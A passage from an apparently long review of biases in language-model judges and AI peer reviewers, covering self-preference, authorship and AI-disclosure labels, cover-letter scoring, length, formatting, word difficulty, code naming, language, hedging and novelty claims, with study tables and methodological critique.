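| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little preference either way, so a judge can be biased for or against its own work. The DeepSeek-R1 release in this table also reviewed papers in *LLM-REVal*. It showed no sign of favouring itself here, which makes self-preference a less likely explanation for its scores in *LLM-REVal*. The comparison is loose, though, because answers to everyday requests are very different from research papers, and because DeepSeek-R1's choice changed with the order of the answers in most pairs.

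As Yang and colleagues define their baseline, subtracting it doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although they say it does. The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for the effects of order, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

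*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer receives from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer receives from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even judges whose answers rarely came first. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

A judge could produce this result without recognising its own style. Models from one family may have learned the same medical claims, including false ones. If a model has learned that an unsafe drug is safe, it may recommend the drug in its answer and then mark that answer as correct. Such an error would distort a ranking just as badly, but it would not be a preference for wording.

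Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge text that none of them had written. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an element of a story, and asked each model to select the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model had recognisable selection habits. The same ten models then scored the selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made each one.

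Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). The study can't show whether models favour their own prose, because it included no prose written by them. It does show that a large raw gap can disappear once the analysis accounts for quality.

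### Authorship labels and disclosed AI use

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges selections of similar quality, each labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". Some of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

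A label that distinguishes machines from people has the opposite effect. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage, and judges chose the one that better matched the intended style. The researchers tested 556 people and 13 language models under three conditions:

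| Labels shown | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. In a further experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, the effect on the models was 25.8 points. Language models are evidently less likely to choose a text labeled "AI-generated", and the label affects them more than it affects people. The first row is also evidence against a universal preference for machine text, since the models preferred neither version when there were no labels. But GPT-4 is an old model, and imitating a literary style is a different task from writing a research paper.

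This problem now affects scientific authors in practice, because some conferences require them to state how they used AI. Leysen and colleagues tested how such statements affect ratings, using 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. They changed only the AI-use section and compared each paper's rating with the one it received when that section said the authors had used no AI. The table shows the average changes, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the six reviewers gave a rating without a written review. One reviewer, Jev, is a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, so the table uses the rating to which it gave the highest probability. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

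| AI reviewer | AI polished the writing | AI agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11* | −2.42* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.37* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48* | −0.52* |

Statements that AI had written code or helped with the research also made no significant difference. The penalty for full AI authorship was usually smaller when the reviewer first wrote a review. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, it fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. The wording of the statements may also have affected the results, since the researchers used only one statement for each level of AI use. The statement for full AI authorship was the only one reporting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the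 paper.

Labels can't explain *LLM-REVal*'s result, because Li and colleagues designed the machine papers to look like human ones. At a conference with mandatory disclosure, however, the preference for machine text and the penalty for disclosing it could work against each other. A fully machine-written paper that disclosed this could lose more than the 0.28 points by which machine papers led in the simulation. A human paper with disclosed polishing could keep whatever it gains from the polishing, since disclosing writing help did not measurably lower scores. These comparisons are across different papers and reviewers, so they are only a rough guide.

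Papers written entirely by humans may also be becoming rare. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements, none of which reported using no AI. Even if all authors use AI, a judge can still be unfair to some of them by preferring one model's writing to another's.

### Job applications

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested this preference in hiring rather than peer review. They matched each of ten real job descriptions with 50 real CVs. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters, and nine of these models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Since all eleven wrote for the same candidates and jobs, differences in the candidates' qualifications can't explain why one model's letters scored higher than another's.

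When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that applicants can run for free on their own computers, scored 0.53 points below it. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, and the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference was more noticeable when the CV was included. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

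The letters differed in content as well as wording, because each model could choose which parts of a CV to mention and how to connect them with the job. Evaluators rewarded closeness in meaning to the job description most, well ahead of readability. A letter that addresses the job more directly is arguably better, so evaluators may have good reason to score it higher. The result is still unfair to candidates if an employer wants to compare qualifications, because the difference in scores came from their choice of writing tool.

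Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone and treated the top 25 as the stronger group. They then gave the stronger candidates letters written by Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker ones letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, this difference in models pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two candidates who changed places even when everyone used the same model. This was the worst combination of models the researchers found.

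No person wrote any of these letters, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluators prefer machine writing to human writing. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Xu et al. that compared the two using résumés. Evaluators chose the résumé they had generated themselves over a human-written equivalent in 67% to 82% of cases. That preference could be for machine writing in general or for the evaluator's own writing. Xu et al. ran only one limited test with a different model as the writer, and some evaluators showed no consistent preference in that test.

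## Length, difficult wording and formatting

Machine-written papers differ from human ones in features that software can count, such as length and word difficulty. A judge that rewards one of these features does so whoever wrote the text. Experiments show that several judges prefer formatted answers and that some prefer longer ones. Most of the evidence about difficult wording is correlational and therefore weaker.

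### Four measures of wording

The distinct n-gram ratio measures how varied a text's vocabulary is. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the ratio is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio for single words is 0.8. Its four two-word sequences are all different, so its ratio for two-word sequences is 1.

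The Flesch–Kincaid grade estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The device cuts noise" has a grade of 0.7 and "The apparatus attenuates interference" has a grade of 24.3, although both have four words and mean nearly the same thing. Because the formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences, it treats a long word as difficult even if every specialist knows it, and it can't detect a badly organised argument.

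Dependency distance measures how far apart grammatically linked words are. "Dog" and "barked" are one position apart in "The dog barked" and four apart in "The dog in the yard barked". Researchers average this distance over all pairs of linked words in a text.

The subclause ratio measures how often a text uses subordinate clauses. "The test failed because the sensor broke" contains one, and "The sensor broke and the test failed" contains none.

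### Difficult abstracts and ChatGPT's scores

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) studied 99,277 journal articles from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, a national assessment in which experts score research from 1 to 4. Kousha and Thelwall gave ChatGPT each article's title and abstract, along with the instructions the human experts had used. They averaged the scores from three versions (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini), then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between these averages and features of the abstracts.

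Abstracts with a higher Flesch–Kincaid grade received significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields and lower scores in one. Expert scores rose with the grade in nine fields and fell in six. The table gives the correlations between grade and score in five fields.

| Field | ChatGPT | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Agriculture | 0.322 | 0.177 |
| Engineering | 0.215 | 0.073 |
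| Chemistry | 0.212 | 0.083 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.113 | 0.013 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.353, is modest. It means that the difficulty of the abstract accounts for about 12% of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking.

The low expert figures are partly an artefact. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. This averaging would weaken the expert correlations even if experts rewarded difficult wording as much as ChatGPT does. They checked this with 500 individually scored articles from each of six health and life science fields. In Clinical Medicine, the correlation with grade was 0.329 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.124 for the individual scores. (Two of the paper's table captions appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its text, which agrees with its results for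 all 34 fields.) However, the individual scores were Thelwall's estimates, so this check compares ChatGPT with one person rather than with the REF's panels.

Abstract length gives better evidence of a real difference between ChatGPT and experts. ChatGPT scored longer abstracts higher in 22 fields and lower in seven, while experts scored them higher in three and lower in 12. Random error in the expert scores could weaken a correlation, but it would not turn so many positive correlations into negative ones. Citation counts also avoid the problem, because each article has its own count. In several medical and scientific fields where ChatGPT favoured difficult abstracts, these abstracts tended to receive slightly fewer citations.

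Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that none of this shows that difficult wording causes higher scores. An abstract about a drug trial may contain longer words than one about a patient survey, but ChatGPT may score the trial higher because of its methods. They cite a study of tourism research in which ChatGPT favoured complex statistics over surveys.

Difficult wording may have little effect on some judges' ratings. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), six open-weight models rated the readability of every NeurIPS abstract from 1987 to 2024. Standard readability formulas show a long decline over this period, but the models' ratings stayed flat or improved slightly, then rose sharply after 2022, when writing assistants based on language models became available. The models may give too little weight to long words and sentences and too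 much to fluency. But the formulas may also exaggerate how difficult technical terms are for specialists, in which case the models' ratings could be more accurate.

### The profile of machine-written papers

Li and colleagues measured the same kinds of features in the papers from *LLM-REVal*, their simulated conference with human and machine submissions. The last column gives each feature's correlation with the review score.

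| Feature | Human papers | Machine papers | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Words per sentence | 11.8 | 9.3 | −0.14 |
| Distinct single words | 0.2598 | 0.4321 | +0.28 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.7069 | 0.8172 | +0.24 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 11.5 | 13.3 | +0.19 |
| Dependency distance | 4.24 | 5.27 | +0.20 |
| Subclause ratio | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

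The machine papers were shorter, with a more varied vocabulary and a higher grade level. Their grammatically linked words were further apart, but they had fewer subordinate clauses. The sentence-level figures are doubtful, though, because research papers rarely average nine to twelve words per sentence, and a distance of four or five positions between linked words is very high for sentences that short. The software may have counted fragments of formulas, headings or references as sentences.

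The correlations don't show that reviewers rewarded these features. They appear to cover human and machine papers together, since their significance levels imply a sample of about 200. Machine papers scored higher on average, so any feature more common in machine papers will correlate with the score, even if no reviewer responds to it. Correlations within the human papers alone would be more informative.

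The difference in vocabulary also needs to be adjusted for length, because the distinct-word ratio falls as a text gets longer. A ten-word sentence may contain no repetition, but a paper of several thousand words repeats "the", "model" and "data" many times and introduces new words ever more slowly. A shorter paper therefore has a higher ratio than a longer one, even if their authors have the same vocabulary.

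By a rough calculation, most of the gap is a real difference in vocabulary, not an effect of length. If the ratios cover whole papers, the average human paper has about 0.2598 × 5,548 ≈ 1,441 different words. Cutting it to 4,615 words could not add new ones, so its ratio could rise to at most 1,441 / 4,615 ≈ 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the machine papers. Researchers can remove the effect of length entirely by comparing samples with the same number of words.

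The machine papers' higher grade level seems to come from longer words. Their shorter sentences would lower the grade, so they must have had more syllables per word. Putting the averages into the formula gives about 2.1 syllables per word for the machine papers and 1.9 for the human ones, if the sentence counts are reliable. Kousha and Thelwall also linked long words to ChatGPT's scores more widely than any other feature, with a positive correlation in 28 of 34 fields. Both studies therefore point to word length, but neither varied it while keeping the content fixed.

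### Why concise papers can win when judges like length

Li and colleagues note that the success of shorter papers contrasts with earlier findings that language models favour longer text. The two results can both be true, because the human and machine papers differed in much more than length.

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 1,000 words. The machine papers are about 930 words shorter, so this costs them about 0.09 points. If their ideas, reported results and vocabulary earn them an extra 0.4 points, they still lead by about 0.3. Shorter papers will then score higher across the whole collection, even though the judge rewards length. (The numbers of points are invented.)

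The findings also concern texts of very different lengths. Tests of length preference typically compare chatbot answers of perhaps one or two hundred words, where a longer answer can look more thorough. A judge that rates a 180-word answer above a 60-word one will not necessarily rate a 5,500-word text above a 4,600-word one.

### Length in controlled comparisons

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers to 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. In 16 pairs the "expanded" version came out shorter, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. The bias score is a difference between two shares:

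bias = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share of verdicts for the shorter answer

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

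All five judges date from 2024 or 2025. The figures for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, but the negative figures are weak evidence of a preference for short answers. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. Chance could easily produce this gap unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Claude's score also rose to +0.14 under a more detailed prompt.

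Soumik added 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This is reassuring about Claude and GPT-4o, which favoured the longer answer when it contained more information but showed no clear preference for padding. It provides little evidence about the other three judges, because a judge that favoured longer answers regardless of content would also choose the complete answer.

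Reward models give clearer evidence that length bias can favor either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares the accuracy of five reward models on school mathematics problems when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose. The verbose solutions came from a prompt that asked for at least two to three times the length with the same answer. A reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when it was verbose. Some of the verbose solutions may have contained new mistakes, which would justify lower scores.

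These results seem to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no relation between extra length and the verdict. Their 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, and for those five the correlation was at most 0.0035. The texts probably explain the difference. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from different chatbots, which vary in quality, while Soumik's pairs were supposed to be equally good. Length may affect the verdict only when little else separates the two answers. It is also possible that the longer ordinary answers were slightly worse, which would hide a preference for length in a correlation. If length is a tie-breaker, it will distort close comparisons most.

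### Formatting

Formatting produced the larger effects in Soumik's study. Each pair presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, a notation for headings, bold type and lists. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o slightly preferred it, with a score of +0.10.

Soumik calls this the dominant bias, since the length scores were mostly lower and the position scores were at most 0.04. The ranking depends partly on how strong each edit was. Adding a single bullet list would probably have had a smaller effect than reformatting the whole answer, and a tenfold expansion might have had a larger effect than a threefold one.

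Some of this preference may be legitimate, because the basic prompt specified no criteria, and headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. The results by subject fit this explanation. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred markdown every time (+1.00). For creative writing, their scores were +0.25 and 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from only ten questions.

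To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik asked two annotators to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The difference from the annotators is convincing for the judge at 97%, which chose markdown in 29 of the 30 pairs. For the judge at 73%, the difference is only about five pairs, which could be chance. This suggests that some judges choose markdown much more often than readers do, but two annotators are too few to establish what readers generally prefer.

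In comparisons between chatbots, the size of a judge's preference for formatting matters more than where it comes from. If one chatbot uses headings and lists by default and another writes paragraphs, a judge can rank the first higher even when their answers contain the same information. A developer who wants to compare only accuracy would have to remove the formatting or put all the answers in the same format.

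### Computer code and other languages

Computer code allows a stricter test, because a program either solves the problem or doesn't, whatever its variables are called. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected correct and incorrect solutions to 200 problems in each of five programming languages. They replaced every variable name with 24 random letters and asked six judges whether the code was correct. The change made judges more likely to answer "correct" in 80% of the combinations tested.

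After the change, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of the correct Python solutions (84.3%, up from 79.7%) but also more of the incorrect ones (48.2%, up from 36.5%). In a further test with the same judge, one-letter names made it stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they grew longer. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that random names make errors harder to find, and the judge accepts code when it finds none.

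Large amounts of unused code had a similar effect. Adding one function that the program never called changed verdicts in no consistent direction. Adding eight such functions made the Python programs five to six times longer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect ones. Since correctness was the only criterion and the added code never ran, the effect is a bias under any reading of the instructions.

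Judges also score the same content differently depending on its language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used professional translations of the same requests and answers in 23 languages. Four prompted judges scored them from 1 to 5, and the averages for the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, giving higher scores to languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also favoured these languages.

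This bias is easy to miss because it raises the scores of good and bad answers alike. When Zhou and colleagues asked evaluators which of two answers in the same language was better, the evaluators' accuracy was usually above 90%. Yet with the same pass mark for every language, the share of answers a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

The direction is surprising, since language models generally perform worse in languages with less training text. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, measured by how low a probability they assigned to its words. Uncertainty did not explain the whole difference, because the language still predicted the score after the researchers adjusted for it. A tendency to score unfamiliar text leniently would also fit the results for randomly named variables,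 and perhaps those for difficult abstracts, but no experiment has tested one explanation across all three.

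## Confident wording, hedging and claims of novelty

AI reviewers tend to give a paper a lower score when it presents the same results cautiously rather than firmly. The best evidence, from experiments with rewritten versions of whole papers, points more to a penalty for heavy hedging than to a reward for confident wording. Papers that claim to be new also score higher, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the wording.

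### Confident and cautious versions of the same papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues selected 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, taking 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper in four styles: confident, cautious, native-like English and non-native-like English. They instructed it to keep all claims, numbers, technical terms and citations, and to write professional academic English in every style. In one example, the confident version has "poses a clear methodological challenge" where the cautious one has "appears challenging". Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately.

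| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Preference ratio | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
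| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six preferences were statistically significant by the sign test. They appeared among both accepted and rejected papers, though Gemini's was not significant for the rejected ones. Shortening the review instructions made little difference. On 126 of the papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ratios between 7.4 and 9.0 under three versions of the prompt.

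The ratio is a poor measure of the effect's size, because random variation adds wins in both directions and pulls the ratio towards 1. GLM 4.7 had a much lower ratio than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but a larger gap in average score (0.78 points against 0.41). Gemini's ratio was about half of GPT-5.5's, but its average gap was larger (0.22 against 0.14). These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, and 85% of the pairs differed by no more than one point. The shifts matter most for papers near the acceptance threshold, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed many of them.

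Whether the English was native-like or non-native-like made almost no difference to the overall rating. The preference ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, and none was significant. Four of the six reviewers gave the native-like versions higher scores for clarity, but the scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed, which is how a reviewer should respond to smoother English.

Confident wording also affected scores more than native-like English did in a test that varied both on 126 papers. All six AI reviewers more often gave the higher score to a confident paper in non-native-like English than to a cautious one in native-like English, and the difference was significant for four of them. But the non-native-like versions contained no grammatical mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how AI reviewers treat papers with faulty English.

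### A penalty for hedging

Most of the difference between the versions comes from added hedges. In a 5,500-word paper, the cautious version would have about 75 hedges, up from 8 in the original, while the confident version would have 18 boosters, up from 10.

The average scores suggest that the hedges are responsible for most of the effect:

| AI reviewer | Original | Native-like / non-native-like | Confident | Cautious |
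|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly lower.

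The originals are an imperfect baseline, because rewriting them in any style lowered Gemini's scores by more than half a point. One possible reason is that Opus had instructions to delete every reference to an appendix. The originals could still mention proofs or extra experiments in appendices that the reviewers never saw.

The native-like and non-native-like versions make a better baseline because they went through the same rewriting process and contain few hedges (2.3 and 1.5 per 1,000 words). Every reviewer scored the confident versions within about 0.1 points of this baseline, while the cautious versions scored roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points below it.

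Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested hedges and boosters separately, using word lists to edit the finished versions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini then scored the edited texts. Increasing hedges in the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words lowered scores from all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the edited version lower for 39% of papers and higher for 6%. Reducing boosters from 3.2 to 1.4 per 1,000 words had a significant effect only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which more often gave the higher score to the version with more boosters (23% against 14%).

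Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores from all three reviewers, possibly because inserting words by rule produces awkward sentences, such as one that combines "clearly" with "may". The same awkwardness could explain part of the drop from added hedges. GPT-5.5 responded almost identically to both kinds of insertion. It lowered the scores of 23% of papers when hedges were added and 21% when boosters were added, and raised the scores of 7% in each case.

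Awkward insertions can't explain the result of the main comparison, though, because Opus wrote those hedges into fluent prose. So together, the two tests mainly show a penalty for heavy hedging. The evidence that boosters matter less is weaker, because the edits removed only 1.8 boosters per 1,000 words but added 6.3 hedges. Judges also don't always choose the more assertive text. In one pair of answers from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 15 of 21 judges preferred the answer that fewer of them rated as more assertive.

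It is unknown how much the penalty matters for ordinary authors. Even the smaller amount of hedging in the separate test was more than four times the average in the original papers, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not test differences of one or two hedges per 1,000 words.

### Whether a hedge changes the claim

The main objection to these results is that Opus may have weakened some claims when it added hedges, in which case the lower scores might be correct.

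The rewriting instructions left some room for the cautious version to weaken claims. Opus had to preserve the strength and scope of every claim, but also to use expressions that "leave greater room for alternative interpretations" where the meaning permitted. For example, one original sentence requires a process to "systematically induce" certain features, while the cautious version requires only that it "plausibly induce" them "in a reasonably systematic manner".

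Deleting hedges and boosters raised the cautious versions' average on AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, from 0.895 to 0.935, while the confident versions stayed at 0.965. The deleted words therefore account for only 0.04 of the original 0.07 gap, and the remaining 0.03 is unexplained.

The remaining 0.03 must come from something else. Some of it may come from hedging that a word list misses, such as changing "evaluate" to "attempt to assess". Deleting the listed words raised the share of sentences identical to the original only from 71.9% to 73.9%, so most of the altered sentences still differed. Some of those differences are trivial, though. For example, deleting "may" from "may reduce" leaves "reduce" where the original had "reduces".

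The separate scores for each criterion partly address the objection. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower on soundness, significance and evidence. A weaker claim may well be less significant, but it also needs less support, so with the same experiments the scores for soundness and evidence should have stayed the same or risen.

The reviewers may have treated the hedges as signs of known but unreported problems. That could be a reasonable guess about a real paper, since authors know more about their data than they publish. It was wrong here because Opus had no information beyond the text. The same mistake would count against an author who hedges out of habit or modesty.

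Macharla Vasu and colleagues do not report any expert check of the altered claims or human scores for the two versions. Although the loss of points is a strong sign of bias, some of it could therefore be a proper response to weaker claims.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues did compare the AI reviewers with people on the original papers. For each paper, they set one human reviewer aside and averaged the scores of the others. They then measured how close the AI reviewer and the set-aside person came to that average:

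alignment = 1 − |reviewer's score − average of the other human scores|

All scores were first converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the held-out humans, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini.

This does not make Claude Sonnet 4.6 a better judge than a human reviewer, because the measure favours scores near the middle of the scale. A reviewer that gave every paper the same average score could do well on it. A harder test is to tell accepted papers from rejected ones. If one paper of each kind is picked at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the accepted one higher 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Converted into probabilities of acceptance, its scores had an average squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.250 for always predicting 50%. Its scores therefore predict the conference's decisions better than chance, but only to a limited degree.

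Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest preference ratio for confident versions among the reviewers, so a model can agree closely with people on unmodified papers and still react strongly to wording. Human reviewers may also penalise heavy hedging, but this comparison did not test that because no people scored the rewritten papers.

### Earlier tests with correct and incorrect answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids the problem of changed claims by asking only whether an answer is correct. It introduced EMBER, a collection of 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of answers to instructions. GPT-4o added expressions of certainty ("very confidently") or doubt ("I'm not sure") to the answers, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. For the factual questions, the judge also received the reference answer, so it had no need to consider how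 confident the answer sounded.

The table shows how often three of the five judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | No added expression | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Expressions of certainty did not make answers more likely to be accepted, which fits the later finding that boosters gain little. Expressions of doubt usually made acceptance less likely, except with GPT-4 Turbo. The size of the drop also depended on the answers being judged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19.0 percentage points for the first set of answers but by only 6.6 for a second set, written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

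People's accuracy was almost the same with no added expression of certainty or doubt (87.3%), with certainty (87.3%) and with doubt (87.0%). Each figure comes from three annotators and 100 answers, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points, but probably not a drop of 19 points.

The penalty for expressing doubt could also reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but this fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. All these judges are obsolete, and their individual figures are weak evidence about current ones.

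### Novelty claims in published abstracts

An author can also express confidence by calling the work new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for such claims in the REF articles they had used to study difficult abstracts. They began with 30,303 common three-word phrases, from which a small language model selected 810 candidates. Both researchers then judged each candidate and kept the 282 they agreed were clear signs of a novelty claim, such as "the first attempt".

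At least one of these phrases appeared in 17.5% of 98,820 abstracts. ChatGPT scored abstracts with such a phrase higher than those without one in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. On a scale from 1 to 4, the difference ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 points in the social sciences.

The difference was mostly in originality, one of the three qualities the REF assesses. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. The difference was largest for originality in 30 of the 34 fields. ChatGPT evidently did not treat a novelty claim as a sign of careful methods, whereas confident wording raised soundness scores in the rewriting experiment.

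None of this shows that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers with new results have more reason to call them new, and a judge of originality should reward new results. ChatGPT also tends to score longer abstracts higher, and these have more room for such phrases. But ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract, so it had little means of checking whether a claim was true.

Differences between similar phrases also suggest that something besides the claim affects scores. The phrases "report the first" and "for the first" both claim priority. Abstracts containing "report the first" scored 0.348 points higher for originality than abstracts with other novelty phrases, but the difference was only 0.094 for the very common "for the first". The gap may reflect the kind of research in which each phrase is usually used.

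Kousha and Thelwall also compared ChatGPT's ranking of the articles with a ranking by expert scores. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to their expert rank, than it ranked other articles, and the difference was significant in 26. This is weak evidence of bias because the expert score is again the average for a whole department, so a department's most and least original articles get the same score. A judge that correctly recognised original articles would also rank them above their department's average, which would produce the same pattern.

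### Novelty, scope and evidence in rewritten papers

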